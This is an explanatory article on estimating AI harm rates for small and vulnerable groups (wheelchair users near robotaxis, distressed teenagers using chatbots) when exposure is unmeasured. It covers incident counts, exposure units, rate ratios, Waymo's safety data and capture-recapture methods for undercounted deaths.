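# Estimating AI Harm Rates for Small and Vulnerable Groups When Usage Is Unknown

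## Why a count of incidents is not a harm rate

The harm rate of an AI system is the number of harms it causes divided by its opportunity to cause them, such as injuries per million miles driven or dangerous replies per million conversations. Companies and regulators mostly publish rates for everyone combined. The rate for one group (children, wheelchair users, people in a mental health crisis) can be very different from the overall rate. It is also much harder to obtain, because it requires knowing how often members of the group use or encounter the system. Outsiders almost never know this, and often the operator doesn't either.

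A city's robotaxis (driverless taxis) may pose a particular risk to pedestrians who use wheelchairs. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) pointed out that nearly all research on how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact assumed an able-bodied pedestrian, and warned that a model built on that assumption could be dangerous to someone crossing in a wheelchair. But because the pedestrian is not a customer, no booking or account records the encounter, and there is no public count of how many wheelchair users the cars pass.

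Another example is a general-purpose chatbot that teenagers turn to when they are in distress. They choose this exposure, and the company has logs, but the logs don't reliably show users' ages. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) distinguish "personal" exposure, which people choose, from "ambient" exposure, which reaches them regardless. They also note that usage data from platforms leave out people who don't use them, and compare this to studying smoking with data only from cigarette purchasers.

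In both cases, the public sees a count of incidents, such as the number of crash reports or of lawsuits and news stories about a chatbot.

### Three factors behind one number

Such a number mixes at least three things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the system is in use, and how often it does harm per unit of use. Written as an identity:

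expected recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, in whatever unit suits the case (miles, encounters, users, conversations). The recording probability is the chance that a harm that occurred appears in the data under the correct group. "Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, since the count in any single repetition varies by chance.

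Suppose there are 30 reports of a chatbot harming teenagers. The numbers in this table are made up, and both columns fit the reports equally well.

| | Heavy use, half recorded | Light use, all recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million sessions | 3 million sessions |
| Harm rate | 6 per million | 10 per million |
| Harms that happen | 60 | 30 |
| Recording probability | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected reports | 30 | 30 |

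The chatbot on the right is two thirds more dangerous per session, but the one on the left hurts twice as many teenagers. Someone who has only the 30 reports can't tell which of the two they are looking at, and infinitely many other combinations also multiply out to 30. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the rate.

The number of incidents can rise while the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and classed a response as bad if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that conversations with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of 1.7, while all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The rate therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries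 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, rose from 2 to 12, which could be mistaken for a sixfold rise in the harm rate.

That fall may be unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the 2.4 and 4 million by multiplying their exposure estimate by the share of undesired responses that OpenAI reported for its own models on difficult test conversations, so the two figures are not independent counts. The falling rate is OpenAI's improving test score, applied to every chatbot on the market. The calculation also treats users of all ages alike, although they note that most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. The rate for teenagers could have risen or fallen.

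Counts of avoided harm have the same problem. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, calculated that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220.6 million driverless miles, up to March 2026. Half a year later, Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported 841 fewer over 271 million miles. The count rose by 134, but the rate barely changed, going from 3.2 to 3.1 crashes avoided per million miles.

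That division is possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which US law doesn't require. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the road safety regulator NHTSA, requires robotaxi operators to report crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The agency warns that its crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American insurers, has asked the agency to make standardized mileage reports compulsory. Those reports would improve estimates of overall crash rates, but they would help less with rates for wheelchair users, whose exposure is the number of times they encounter the vehicles. Estimating that number from mileage would require knowing how many wheelchair users the vehicles encounter per mile.

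### What chance does to a count

Even with the exposure known exactly, a count wobbles. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events turn up when they occur independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It has a single parameter, the expected count, and its typical spread is the square root of that count, so a system that should produce 30 reports a year will often produce 25 or 36. (The independence is an idealization. One faulty software update can cause a whole batch of harms, and then the real spread is wider.)

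A confidence interval expresses chance variation as a range for the unknown quantity. If the statistical model holds, a method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. For example, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

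For 30 recorded harms, the exact Poisson interval runs from about 20 to 43 expected reports. In the constructed example, this means 4.0 to 8.6 harms per million sessions if the left column is correct, and 6.7 to 14.3 if the right column is. These ranges overlap. With ten times as many sessions in both columns and 300 reports, the intervals shrink to 5.3–6.7 and 8.9–11.2 and no longer overlap, but the reports still fit both columns equally well. The extra reports make each estimate more precise, but they don't test the assumption about exposure and recording behind it.

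Bayesian estimation leads to the same conclusion. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible before the counts come in, and then reweights each possibility in proportion to how well it predicts the counts. The result is the posterior. If the prior gives the two columns even odds, 30 reports leave the odds even because both columns predict them equally well, and 300 reports would do the same. Shifting the odds takes outside information, such as a survey of how many teenagers use the product.

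### Small, vulnerable and unmeasured

People who write about risks to minority groups tend to treat three difficulties as one: the group may be small, its members may be more easily hurt, and its exposure may be unknown. Wheelchair users in robotaxi traffic face all three, and this overlap is probably why the difficulties are so hard to separate. But each also occurs without the others, and each needs to be handled differently.

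Waymo's Atlanta operation illustrates the problem of small numbers alone, because the company knows its mileage there, which was 5.4 million miles up to March 2026. It recorded no serious-injury crashes over that distance and lists this as a 100% reduction. At the human rate for the area, 0.23 per million miles, about 1.2 such crashes would be expected, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still record zero 29% of the time. A few tens of millions more miles would show whether the zero reflects safer driving or chance.

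A large data set does little to make the estimate for a small group within it more precise. Waymo explains this with a school exam that 30% of a district fails. If 10 students in a class of 20 fail, the class's failure rate is not statistically distinguishable from the district's. Comparing the class with 100,000 students instead of 1,000 barely narrows the uncertainty interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 students in the class.

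An operator can have this problem with its own fleet. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise stated in internal papers that it had "low exposure" to children and so "very few events to estimate risk from". More driving would eventually have produced more events, but those events would have been injuries to children.

A group's vulnerability is part of the harm rate being estimated. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines vulnerable road users as people at "increased risk" from road hazards and with "higher susceptibility" to them, and each can raise the harm rate separately. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a fleet hits wheelchair users and walking pedestrians equally often per encounter, but that 80% of collisions with wheelchair users cause injury, compared with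 40% of collisions with walking pedestrians. The harm rate for wheelchair users is double, even though the cars detect and avoid both groups equally well. The rate would also double if the fleet failed to recognize wheelchairs and hit their users twice as often, with the same chance of injury per collision. More data would measure the doubling more precisely in either case, but explaining it requires counting collisions as well as injuries.

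Even for a large group, incident reports alone can't give a harm rate if nobody has measured exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, and 12% used them specifically for emotional support. But nobody has measured how many conversations involved a teenager in distress, and more incident reports won't provide that number, just as 300 reports could not show which of the columns above was correct. Estimating the rate requires another kind of data: a survey, a company disclosure, a direct test of the system, or a comparison that doesn't need the missing number.

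Incident reports can also omit the group that the harmed person belongs to. The reporting duty covers crashes in which a car strikes a vulnerable road user, a term that includes people travelling in wheelchairs in NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2*. In NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), the field for what the car hit offers only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "other" for people outside vehicles. The wheelchair may appear in the written narrative, unless the company has asked the agency to keep that confidential. This lowers the recording probability for wheelchair users in the identity, and collecting more reports on the same form does not raise it.

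### Absolute rates and rate ratios

Some questions don't require a full denominator. An absolute rate has a unit, such as crashes per million miles, while a rate ratio divides one such rate by another and has no unit. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The rate ratio is 0.32, which means Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The absolute difference is 2.8 crashes per million miles.

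Now compare two groups that meet the same system. Dividing the identity for one group by the identity for the other and rearranging gives

rate ratio = (ratio of recorded harms) ÷ (ratio of exposures) ÷ (ratio of recording probabilities)

Suppose that 4 of 100 recorded pedestrian injuries are to wheelchair users, and that wheelchair users make up 1% of the fleet's encounters with pedestrians. The ratio of recorded harms is 4 to 96 and the ratio of exposures is 1 to 99, so the rate ratio is about 4.1. Total exposure cancels out, so the result is the same whether the fleet had a million encounters or a billion. The only usage figure needed is the group's share of exposure, here 1%, which an observer at a street corner can estimate far more easily than the total. Traffic researchers sometimes estimate this share from the crash records themselves, using a method called quasi-induced exposure.

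This can go wrong because the last term of the formula disappears only when both groups' harms are equally likely to be recorded. If a wheelchair user's injury is half as likely as anyone else's to be recorded and correctly labelled, the true ratio is 8.3.

A ratio between groups also leaves out the absolute risk. Four times as dangerous could mean four injuries per billion encounters or four per thousand, and a city deciding whether to let the fleet operate would want to know which. And a high ratio doesn't show that the robotaxi is worse for wheelchair users than human drivers are, because human drivers may well hit them disproportionately often too. Comparing the robotaxi with human drivers requires a separate ratio with its own exposures.

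### How an average hides one percent

The overall harm rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of exposure. If a group with 1% of the exposure suffers harm at a rate of 10 per million and everybody else at 1 per million, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 per million. The group's tenfold risk raises the average by only 9%, which cannot be distinguished from ordinary chance variation unless the total count reaches several hundred. The average does limit how high the group's rate can be, because the group cannot account for more than all of the harm, but for a group with 1% of the exposure that limit is a hundred times the average.

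An operator can reveal differences between large subgroups by breaking down its figures. Waymo publishes miles and crashes for each city, so readers can see that its 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average across cities that include San Francisco, at 90%, and Los Angeles, at 62%. For pedestrians, it counted 6 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 81, but it publishes no breakdown of miles and crashes by disability or age.

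Suppose, for illustration, that wheelchair users would have accounted for 1% of those 81 crashes, or 0.8 of a crash. If the robotaxis were three times as dangerous to them as human drivers are, the expected count would be 2.4. Two or three of the six crashes could then have injured a wheelchair user, and the published reduction for pedestrians would still be 93%. Even if none of the six did, the threefold danger could not be ruled out, because an expected count of 2.4 gives zero about one time in eleven.

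## Defining the harm, the group and the unit of exposure

An analyst who wants the missing rate for wheelchair users must first define that rate exactly. "How dangerous are robotaxis to wheelchair users?" has no numerical answer until the analyst specifies who counts as a wheelchair user, which harms count and what to divide them by. Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form for such questions, modelled on one that doctors use for clinical questions. It has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure.

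For the two running examples, the questions could read:

- Among encounters in which a pedestrian using a wheelchair crosses the path of a moving robotaxi in San Francisco, in how many does the robotaxi hit and injure that person, per calendar year?
- Among conversations in which a US user aged 13 to 17 seeks support from a general-purpose chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them, per calendar year?

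The chatbot question is a narrower version of one that Mengesha and colleagues asked about users of all ages. They also asked how many incidents involving injury or property damage self-driving cars have per million miles, and their answer is about 9.4 in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. That rate is reasonable for a fleet, but it gives little information about harm to pedestrians, since a dented bumper counts as much as a broken leg.

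### Drawing the edges of the group and the harm

Small differences in wording change who is in the group. Some people use a wheelchair only for long distances, so the robotaxi question is limited to pedestrians who are using one at the time. The chatbot question is about users' real ages, not the ages they typed in.

A familiar category can also include people who face different risks. In US police data for 2016 to 2020, 43% of injured pedestrians under ten had darted into the road, compared with 19% of those aged 10 to 19 (Swedler, Ali and colleagues, 2024, *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*). A robotaxi might be very good at braking for a child who runs out from behind a parked car but less good at responding to something teenagers do, and a single rate for "children" would average the two risks.

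Narrow questions match few cases, though. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. An incident database would contain few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or people who survived an attempt. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question is too narrow and may need revising. Adding the adults would produce more cases, but the result would no longer be a rate for teenagers. For a vulnerable group, it is usually better to widen the risk event (attempts as well as deaths) or the timeframe (three years instead of one), because both keep the group intact.

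The choice of harm can change how groups compare. In the data that Swedler and colleagues analysed, injured pedestrians under ten were about half as likely to die as those in their twenties, while injured cyclists under ten were a third more likely to die than those in their twenties. Counting deaths instead of injuries therefore makes young pedestrians look safer relative to adults, and young cyclists less safe.

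A chatbot harm rate can count either bad replies or people who come to harm. The question above is about bad replies, which are far more common than suicides and which researchers can provoke in tests. But most people who receive a bad reply probably don't hurt themselves. The rate of bad replies is therefore a harm rate only in the sense that the question defines, and reading it as a rate of injury requires an assumption about what the replies lead to.

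### How dividing by miles turned 1.25 into 4.5

The unit of exposure can matter more than any of this. For example, Raifman and Choma (2022) compared the death rates of American road users by race in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*. They took deaths from the federal census of fatal crashes, averaged over 2016 to 2018, and miles traveled from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, in which a sample of Americans recorded their trips.

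Black cyclists died at a rate of 33.7 per 100 million miles and White cyclists at 7.5, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio was only 1.25 in an earlier analysis that divided deaths by population.

Nearly all of the gap comes from how much each group cycles. White Americans cycled an estimated 33 miles per person per year and Black Americans 8.6. Multiplying the published rates and miles gives roughly 118 deaths a year among Black cyclists and 474 among White cyclists. Dividing those deaths by population gives a Black-to-White ratio of about 1.2, close to the earlier result, and dividing them by miles gives 4.5.

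Both ratios are correct, but the per-resident ratio compares how many cycling deaths each community has for its size, while the per-mile ratio compares how dangerous it is to ride a mile. Raifman and Choma consider the per-mile figure the more accurate measure of disparity, because dividing by population assumes that everyone cycles equally far. But they want policymakers to close both gaps. If two groups had the same death rate per resident, one might still ride little and at great risk, and if they had the same rate per mile, one might still lack access to safe cycling.

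The 4.5 is also much less certain than it looks. The survey included few Black cyclists, so the estimate of 350 million miles a year has a 95% confidence interval of 160 to 530 million. Dividing 118 deaths by each end of that range gives about 74 and 22 deaths per 100 million miles, which nearly matches the interval Raifman and Choma report for the death rate (21.8 to 73.8). Nearly all of the stated uncertainty therefore comes from the mileage estimate. Chance variation in the roughly 350 deaths over three years would add a typical error of only about 5%.

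The interval is lopsided because the uncertain quantity, mileage, is the denominator. If the true mileage is half the estimate, the rate doubles, but if it is 50% higher, the rate falls by only a third. With the White rate held at its estimate, the ratio could lie between about 2.9 and 9.8. Even the low end is more than twice the per-resident figure, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the correction but not its size. Raifman and Choma's only conclusion about cycling is that Black Americans seem to be at higher risk than White Americans. They had too few respondents to give separate cycling rates for cities or for darkness.

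A few extreme records can also distort survey mileage. Walking trips of more than 30 miles were rare in the survey but made up a quarter of the weighted walking mileage, mostly because of five recorded trips of over 1,000 miles. Raifman and Choma discarded these as likely errors. Keeping them would have made walking look considerably safer than it is.

### Choosing among the units

Miles are one option among several, and the table sets out the main ones.

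| Unit | What the rate describes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | How heavily the harm falls on a community | The group travels or uses the system less than others do |
| Users | The risk to a person who uses the system | Some people use it far more than others, and bystanders are not users |
| Hours | The risk of spending time near or with the system | Some people need more time for the same task |
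| Miles | The risk of covering a distance | The number of people nearby varies from mile to mile |
| Encounters | The risk each time a person and a vehicle meet | Analysts define an encounter differently, or the group avoids the worst places |
| Conversations | How often a chatbot fails someone who turns to it | Some conversations run to thousands of messages |

A rate per resident is the easiest to calculate, since a census supplies the denominator, and it is the one most likely to make a vulnerable group look safe. Swedler and colleagues found that pedestrians under 20 had lower injury rates per resident than adults in their twenties and thirties. They could not adjust for how much each age group walks, because they knew of no source for the miles that pedestrians and cyclists travel. (The household travel survey does estimate walking miles, so a rough adjustment may be possible.)

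But they also cite an experiment in which children and adults crossed a busy road in a simulator. In it, 8% of the six-year-olds, 5% of the ten-year-olds and none of the adults made a crossing decision that would have got them hit. So children are probably in more danger than adults per crossing, even though they look safer per resident. If a robotaxi company reported child injuries per resident, its rate would fall when more parents kept their children indoors, even if its cars were no safer.

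One group can have a higher harm rate per user while another has a higher rate per conversation. Suppose a million teenagers each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 60 of these conversations end in harm. Ten million adults each have 4 conversations, and 200 end in harm. That is 60 harms per million teenage users and 20 per million adult users, so a teenager's risk is three times an adult's. But per million conversations, there are 3 harms for teenagers and 5 for adults. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use the chatbot needs the rate per user, while an engineer checking whether it handles teenagers worse than adults needs the rate per conversation.

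Measuring exposure in hours creates a similar problem for people who move slowly. If one pedestrian takes 20 seconds to cross a street, others take 10, and the danger per second is the same for everyone, the slow pedestrian runs twice the risk per crossing. A rate per hour spent in the road would show no disparity, because it measures the danger from traffic rather than the risk each person faces in getting across.

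The population that is easiest to estimate is sometimes too broad. For a question about fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues used an easily estimated exposed population as the denominator instead of the number of people whom fraudsters target. They called it "a rather weak denominator" because only the number targeted was relevant to the harm they cared about. A robotaxi study would have the same problem if it divided injuries by all the wheelchair users in a city, including those who live where the cars never go.

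#### Avoided streets and safety in numbers

A rate per encounter comes closest to what a pedestrian means by danger, but it covers only the encounters that people were willing to have. Suppose that each wheelchair user in a city crosses a robotaxi's path 500 times a year, 100 of them at a junction where the risk is ten times higher than elsewhere. If they all stop using that junction and don't replace those trips, injuries per resident fall by 71% and injuries per encounter by 64%, even though the cars are no safer and the wheelchair users have lost a fifth of their crossings. Separate rates for the junction and for other streets would show that the risk in each place had not changed, as long as a few people still crossed at the junction. Otherwise the only sign would be the fall in the number of encounters, which is a reason to publish that number along with the rate.

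Dividing by exposure also assumes that harm rises in proportion to exposure, which may be false for pedestrians and cyclists. Swedler and colleagues mention a study that found fewer pedestrian and cyclist deaths in US states where more people walked and cycled, a pattern known as safety in numbers. Better paths and more alert drivers could both explain it. If twice as many wheelchair users used a city's streets and their injuries rose by only half, the injury rate per encounter would fall by a quarter without any change to the vehicles. A comparison of rates in two cities would then partly reflect how common wheelchair users are in each. The same effect could account for some of the high death rate per mile among Black cyclists, if they tend to ride where few others do.

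With chatbots, by contrast, harm probably grows faster than use. Mengesha and colleagues note that the suicides in the news often followed thousands of messages, and that models differ in how far their responses degrade over long conversations. If the risk grows as a conversation goes on, a group with long conversations will have a high rate of harm per conversation even if the chatbot treats its members like everyone else. Reporting the rate separately for short and long conversations would help, as would counting messages.

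### What Waymo's miles can and cannot show

Waymo's published results measure exposure in vehicle miles. The latest release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counted 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93 (93% fewer). For cyclists the figures are 9 and 65 (86% fewer), and for motorcyclists 8 and 43 (82% fewer).

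Waymo estimates the human figures from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. Its analysts count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. They raise the count of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported to the police, then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The resulting human benchmark differs greatly between cities, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

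The analysts also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the denominator includes both vehicles' miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. If an outsider divided a robotaxi fleet's crashes by its own miles and compared the result with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

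The size of the correction for unreported crashes hardly affects the result. Swedler and colleagues compared police and hospital data on people under 40 and estimated that about 16% of non-fatal pedestrian injuries were missing from the police data, half of the 32% that Waymo assumes for all injury crashes. Using 16% would lower the benchmark from 93 pedestrian crashes to about 75, and the reduction from 93% to 91%.

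Vehicle miles work for this comparison because of a simple identity:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × injuries per encounter

If robotaxis and human drivers use the same streets at the same hours, they meet about the same number of pedestrians per mile. That number cancels when the analyst divides one injury rate per mile by the other, so the result is also the ratio of injury rates per encounter. In principle this holds for wheelchair users too, so the comparison would require crash records that identify wheelchair users for both robotaxis and human drivers, but no count of encounters.

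The cancellation is weaker for groups that are out only at certain times. Waymo cannot match its benchmark by time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, they meet fewer children per mile and would injure fewer even if they were no better at avoiding them.

Mileage alone is not enough to calculate an injury rate per encounter or to compare children with adults. Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles would be about 5 per billion encounters if the cars passed 5 pedestrians per mile, and about 0.5 per billion if they passed 50. Both densities are invented. For children or wheelchair users, the number of injuries is unknown as well as the number of encounters.

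Passenger injuries need another unit of exposure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty car can hit a pedestrian but can't injure a passenger, so if half of all miles are empty, the rate of passenger injuries per occupied mile is twice the rate per vehicle mile. Waymo argues that empty cars are unlikely to explain its overall results, because its injury counts include people outside the car and because crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, fell by a similar amount. This is a good defence of the overall comparison, but it doesn't provide a rate for passengers who use wheelchairs. For them, the ride may be a better unit than the mile, because they get in and out once per ride, however long the journey is.

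### Checking the data against the claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, offer a systematic way to catch such gaps. They observe that people often compare systems using data that a company or regulator collected for monitoring and never designed for comparison. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the measurements to a claim. The analyst starts from the claim and works out what evidence it would require, instead of starting from the available data.

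The contract has five requirements. The outcome must represent what the claim is about (construct). The denominator must measure the relevant opportunity for harm (exposure). The claim must apply only to the places and conditions the data cover (domain). The analyst must document how events get into the data (capture). The analyst must also state who has access to the data, who chose the comparison and whether outsiders can check it (governance). Here are two claims about Waymo's cars, tested against the company's published data.

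| Requirement | "They have fewer pedestrian injury crashes per mile than human drivers" | "They are no more dangerous to a child than to an adult, per encounter" |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Injury crashes, with similar definitions for both kinds of driver | Injuries to children and to adults, which the published totals don't separate |
| Exposure | Vehicle miles, available for both | Encounters by age, not available |
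| Domain | Five urban areas, no freeways, hardly any snow | The same, and also the hours when children are out |
| Capture | Company reports against police records, with a correction | Would need the age of each injured pedestrian |
| Governance | Waymo chose the benchmark but publishes data for repeating the analysis | Outsiders have no encounter data to check |

The claim about miles holds up well, but the claim about children fails, even though both concern the same cars and crashes. Lin and colleagues point out that this leaves outsiders in an awkward position, because the organisation with the best exposure data usually has the most to gain from a good result. They ask for open methods, independent replication and controlled access to the data, but they don't conclude that operators' analyses are worthless.

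The same test applies to chatbot figures. The share of undesired replies that OpenAI reports does not work as a harm rate for distressed teenagers. It fails on exposure because the test conversations were chosen for difficulty and are not a sample of what teenagers write, and on domain because the figure isn't specific to their age group.

The contract is a conceptual proposal, and it lists mismatches but not their sizes. Halving the correction for unreported crashes moved Waymo's pedestrian result by two percentage points, while the unknown number of pedestrians per mile could change the rate per encounter tenfold. The contract would list both simply as things to disclose. An analyst should therefore put a plausible range on each mismatch and recalculate the result at both ends before deciding whether the claim still holds.

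Lin and colleagues also want developers to settle these questions before they deploy a system, because exposure that nobody recorded may be impossible to recover later. A robotaxi has to detect nearby pedestrians to drive, so an operator could probably log encounters from the first day of service, and perhaps flag those involving wheelchairs. If the operator kept no log and deleted the recordings, it could not reconstruct those encounters a year later.

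## Counting harms when records are incomplete

The numerator of a harm rate is the number of harms that members of the group actually suffered. Records nearly always undercount these harms, for two reasons. Sometimes nobody records the event. A teenager who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot and tells no one leaves no trace outside the company's logs. In other cases, somebody records the event but leaves out the group, as when a crash file lists a dead wheelchair user simply as a pedestrian. Both problems lower the recording probability, but the analyst has to find unrecorded harms in another source or infer them, whereas unlabelled harms are already on file and only need to be assigned to the right group.

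Records can miss a larger share of harms in some groups than in others. Swedler and colleagues found that the police data missed about 16% of non-fatal pedestrian injuries and about 37% of cyclist injuries. The ratio of cyclist to pedestrian injuries in the police data is therefore a quarter too low.

### Wheelchair users killed as pedestrians

Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated how many wheelchair users died as pedestrians in American road crashes from 2006 to 2012. They used two incomplete lists. The federal register of fatal crashes on public roads, which is based on police reports and has codes for wheelchairs, contained 185 such deaths. A search of US newspapers for headlines that mentioned a wheelchair along with a death and a road or vehicle produced 107. Kraemer and Benton treated two records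 as the same death if the place, date, age and sex agreed. They found 37 deaths on both lists, which left 255 different deaths in total.

Capture-recapture uses that overlap to estimate how many deaths are on neither list. Ecologists invented it for counting animals: they catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch carry marks. Here, 37 of the 107 deaths in the news, or 35%, also had a wheelchair code in the register. If the deaths in the news were typical, the codes caught about 35% of all such deaths, and 185 is 35% of roughly 535. Kraemer and Benton used a version known as the Chapman formula, which corrects a bias in small samples:

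deaths ≈ (107 + 1) × (185 + 1) ÷ (37 + 1) − 1 = (108 × 186 ÷ 38) − 1 ≈ 528

The 95% confidence interval runs from 409 to 647. More than half of the estimated deaths, about 273, were on neither list.

They estimated from a Census Bureau survey that Americans used wheelchairs for 25.5 million person-years over the period (one person-year is one person for one year). Dividing 528 deaths by this gives 2.07 per 100,000 person-years, 36% above the rate of 1.52 for the whole population. The register's 185 coded deaths alone would have given 0.73, about half the rate for the whole population, and all 255 known deaths would have given 1.00. Wheelchair users therefore appear to be at higher risk only when the count includes an estimate of the deaths missing from both lists.

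Kraemer and Benton then searched the federal register for the 70 deaths, out of 107 in the news, that only the newspapers had linked to a wheelchair. They found 67 of them, recorded as pedestrian deaths without a wheelchair code. The other 3 were missing from the register. Nearly all of the undercount therefore came from missing labels, even though the register's form has a code for wheelchairs, which the federal form for robotaxi crashes lacks.

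The 36% figure, which BMJ reported under the headline *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes*, also isn't adjusted for age. Wheelchair users are older than the general population, and older pedestrians die more often. A rough adjustment using Kraemer and Benton's figures by age group gives about 510 expected deaths among wheelchair users aged 30 and over if they had died at the same rates as other people their age, compared with an estimated 528. Most of the overall excess therefore seems to come from age. An excess remains for men, with an estimated 416 deaths against about 290 expected, while women in wheelchairs had a somewhat lower death rate than women in general. These rates are also per person, not per crossing.

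### Which way the estimate errs

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the overlap. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, a New Zealand study, gives four further assumptions: the population is closed (both lists draw on the same set of events), matching is accurate, the lists are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

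A few matching errors can change the estimate a lot because the overlap is small. If Kraemer and Benton had missed five true matches, their estimate should have been 466 instead of 528. They probably didn't, because they later found nearly all the unmatched news deaths in the register and could see that those records lacked the wheelchair code.

The study compared the two lists on six characteristics to check whether they represented the same population. Only age came close to a statistically significant difference, with a mean of 61.8 in the register and 58.5 in the news, and six tests have a 47% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't detect deaths that both lists tend to miss. If local papers and police both overlooked wheelchairs in poor rural counties, the two lists would still look alike.

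Unequal chances of being recorded matter less if the analyst can split the cases into groups and estimate each one separately. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* matched 97 road deaths from a hospital with 143 from the police and found 36 in common, giving an estimate of 380 deaths in total. The police list had a larger share of men and pedestrians and a smaller share of passengers, so the assumption of equal chances was false. Yet the total changed little when deaths were estimated separately by sex (364) or by type of road user (370). Estimates for small groups are less certain because they can rest on very few matches. The estimate for passengers rested on four, and was 105 with an interval from 39 to 171.

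Dependence between the lists is harder to deal with. If appearing on one list multiplies the chance of appearing on the other by *d*, the overlap is *d* times what it would be if the lists were independent. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is roughly the true number divided by *d*. The hypothetical figures below show this for 1,000 deaths and two lists of 300 each.

| Relation between the lists | *d* | Deaths on both | Estimated total |
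|---|---|---|---|
| Negative dependence | 0.67 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Independence | 1 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Positive dependence | 1.67 | 150 | 600 |

Positive dependence makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low. Kraemer and Benton's lists are probably positively dependent. The register draws on police reports, as do newspapers in some towns, and an officer who notices the wheelchair may both code it and mention it to a reporter. If so, there were more than 528 deaths. For the overall rate to be no higher than the general population's, the true number would have to be about 388, and deaths in the news would have to be 27% less likely than average to have a wheelchair code, for which there is no obvious reason.

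With only two lists, the analyst can't estimate *d* from the data. A third list helps, because the analyst can then check whether cases on list A are more likely to be on list B, both among cases on list C and among cases not on it. The New Zealand study did this for crashes among 2,590 cyclists, using log-linear models, which predict how many cases fall into each combination of lists while allowing for associations between the lists. The models also estimate the number of crashes on no list, which nobody can observe. The study averaged over several models instead of relying on one. The analyst still has to assume that no dependence affects all the lists at once.

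### Can AI incident databases serve as the two lists?

The obvious sources of records on AI harms are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports, though they process them differently.

Volunteers and editors submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them and group them into incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database by March 2025. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most others had submitted only one. The most prolific submitters were also editors of the database. Its contents therefore depend partly on what these few people read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that the backgrounds of submitters and reviewers may bias such collections, and notes that 47% of incidents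 in another database, AIAAIC, came from the United States.

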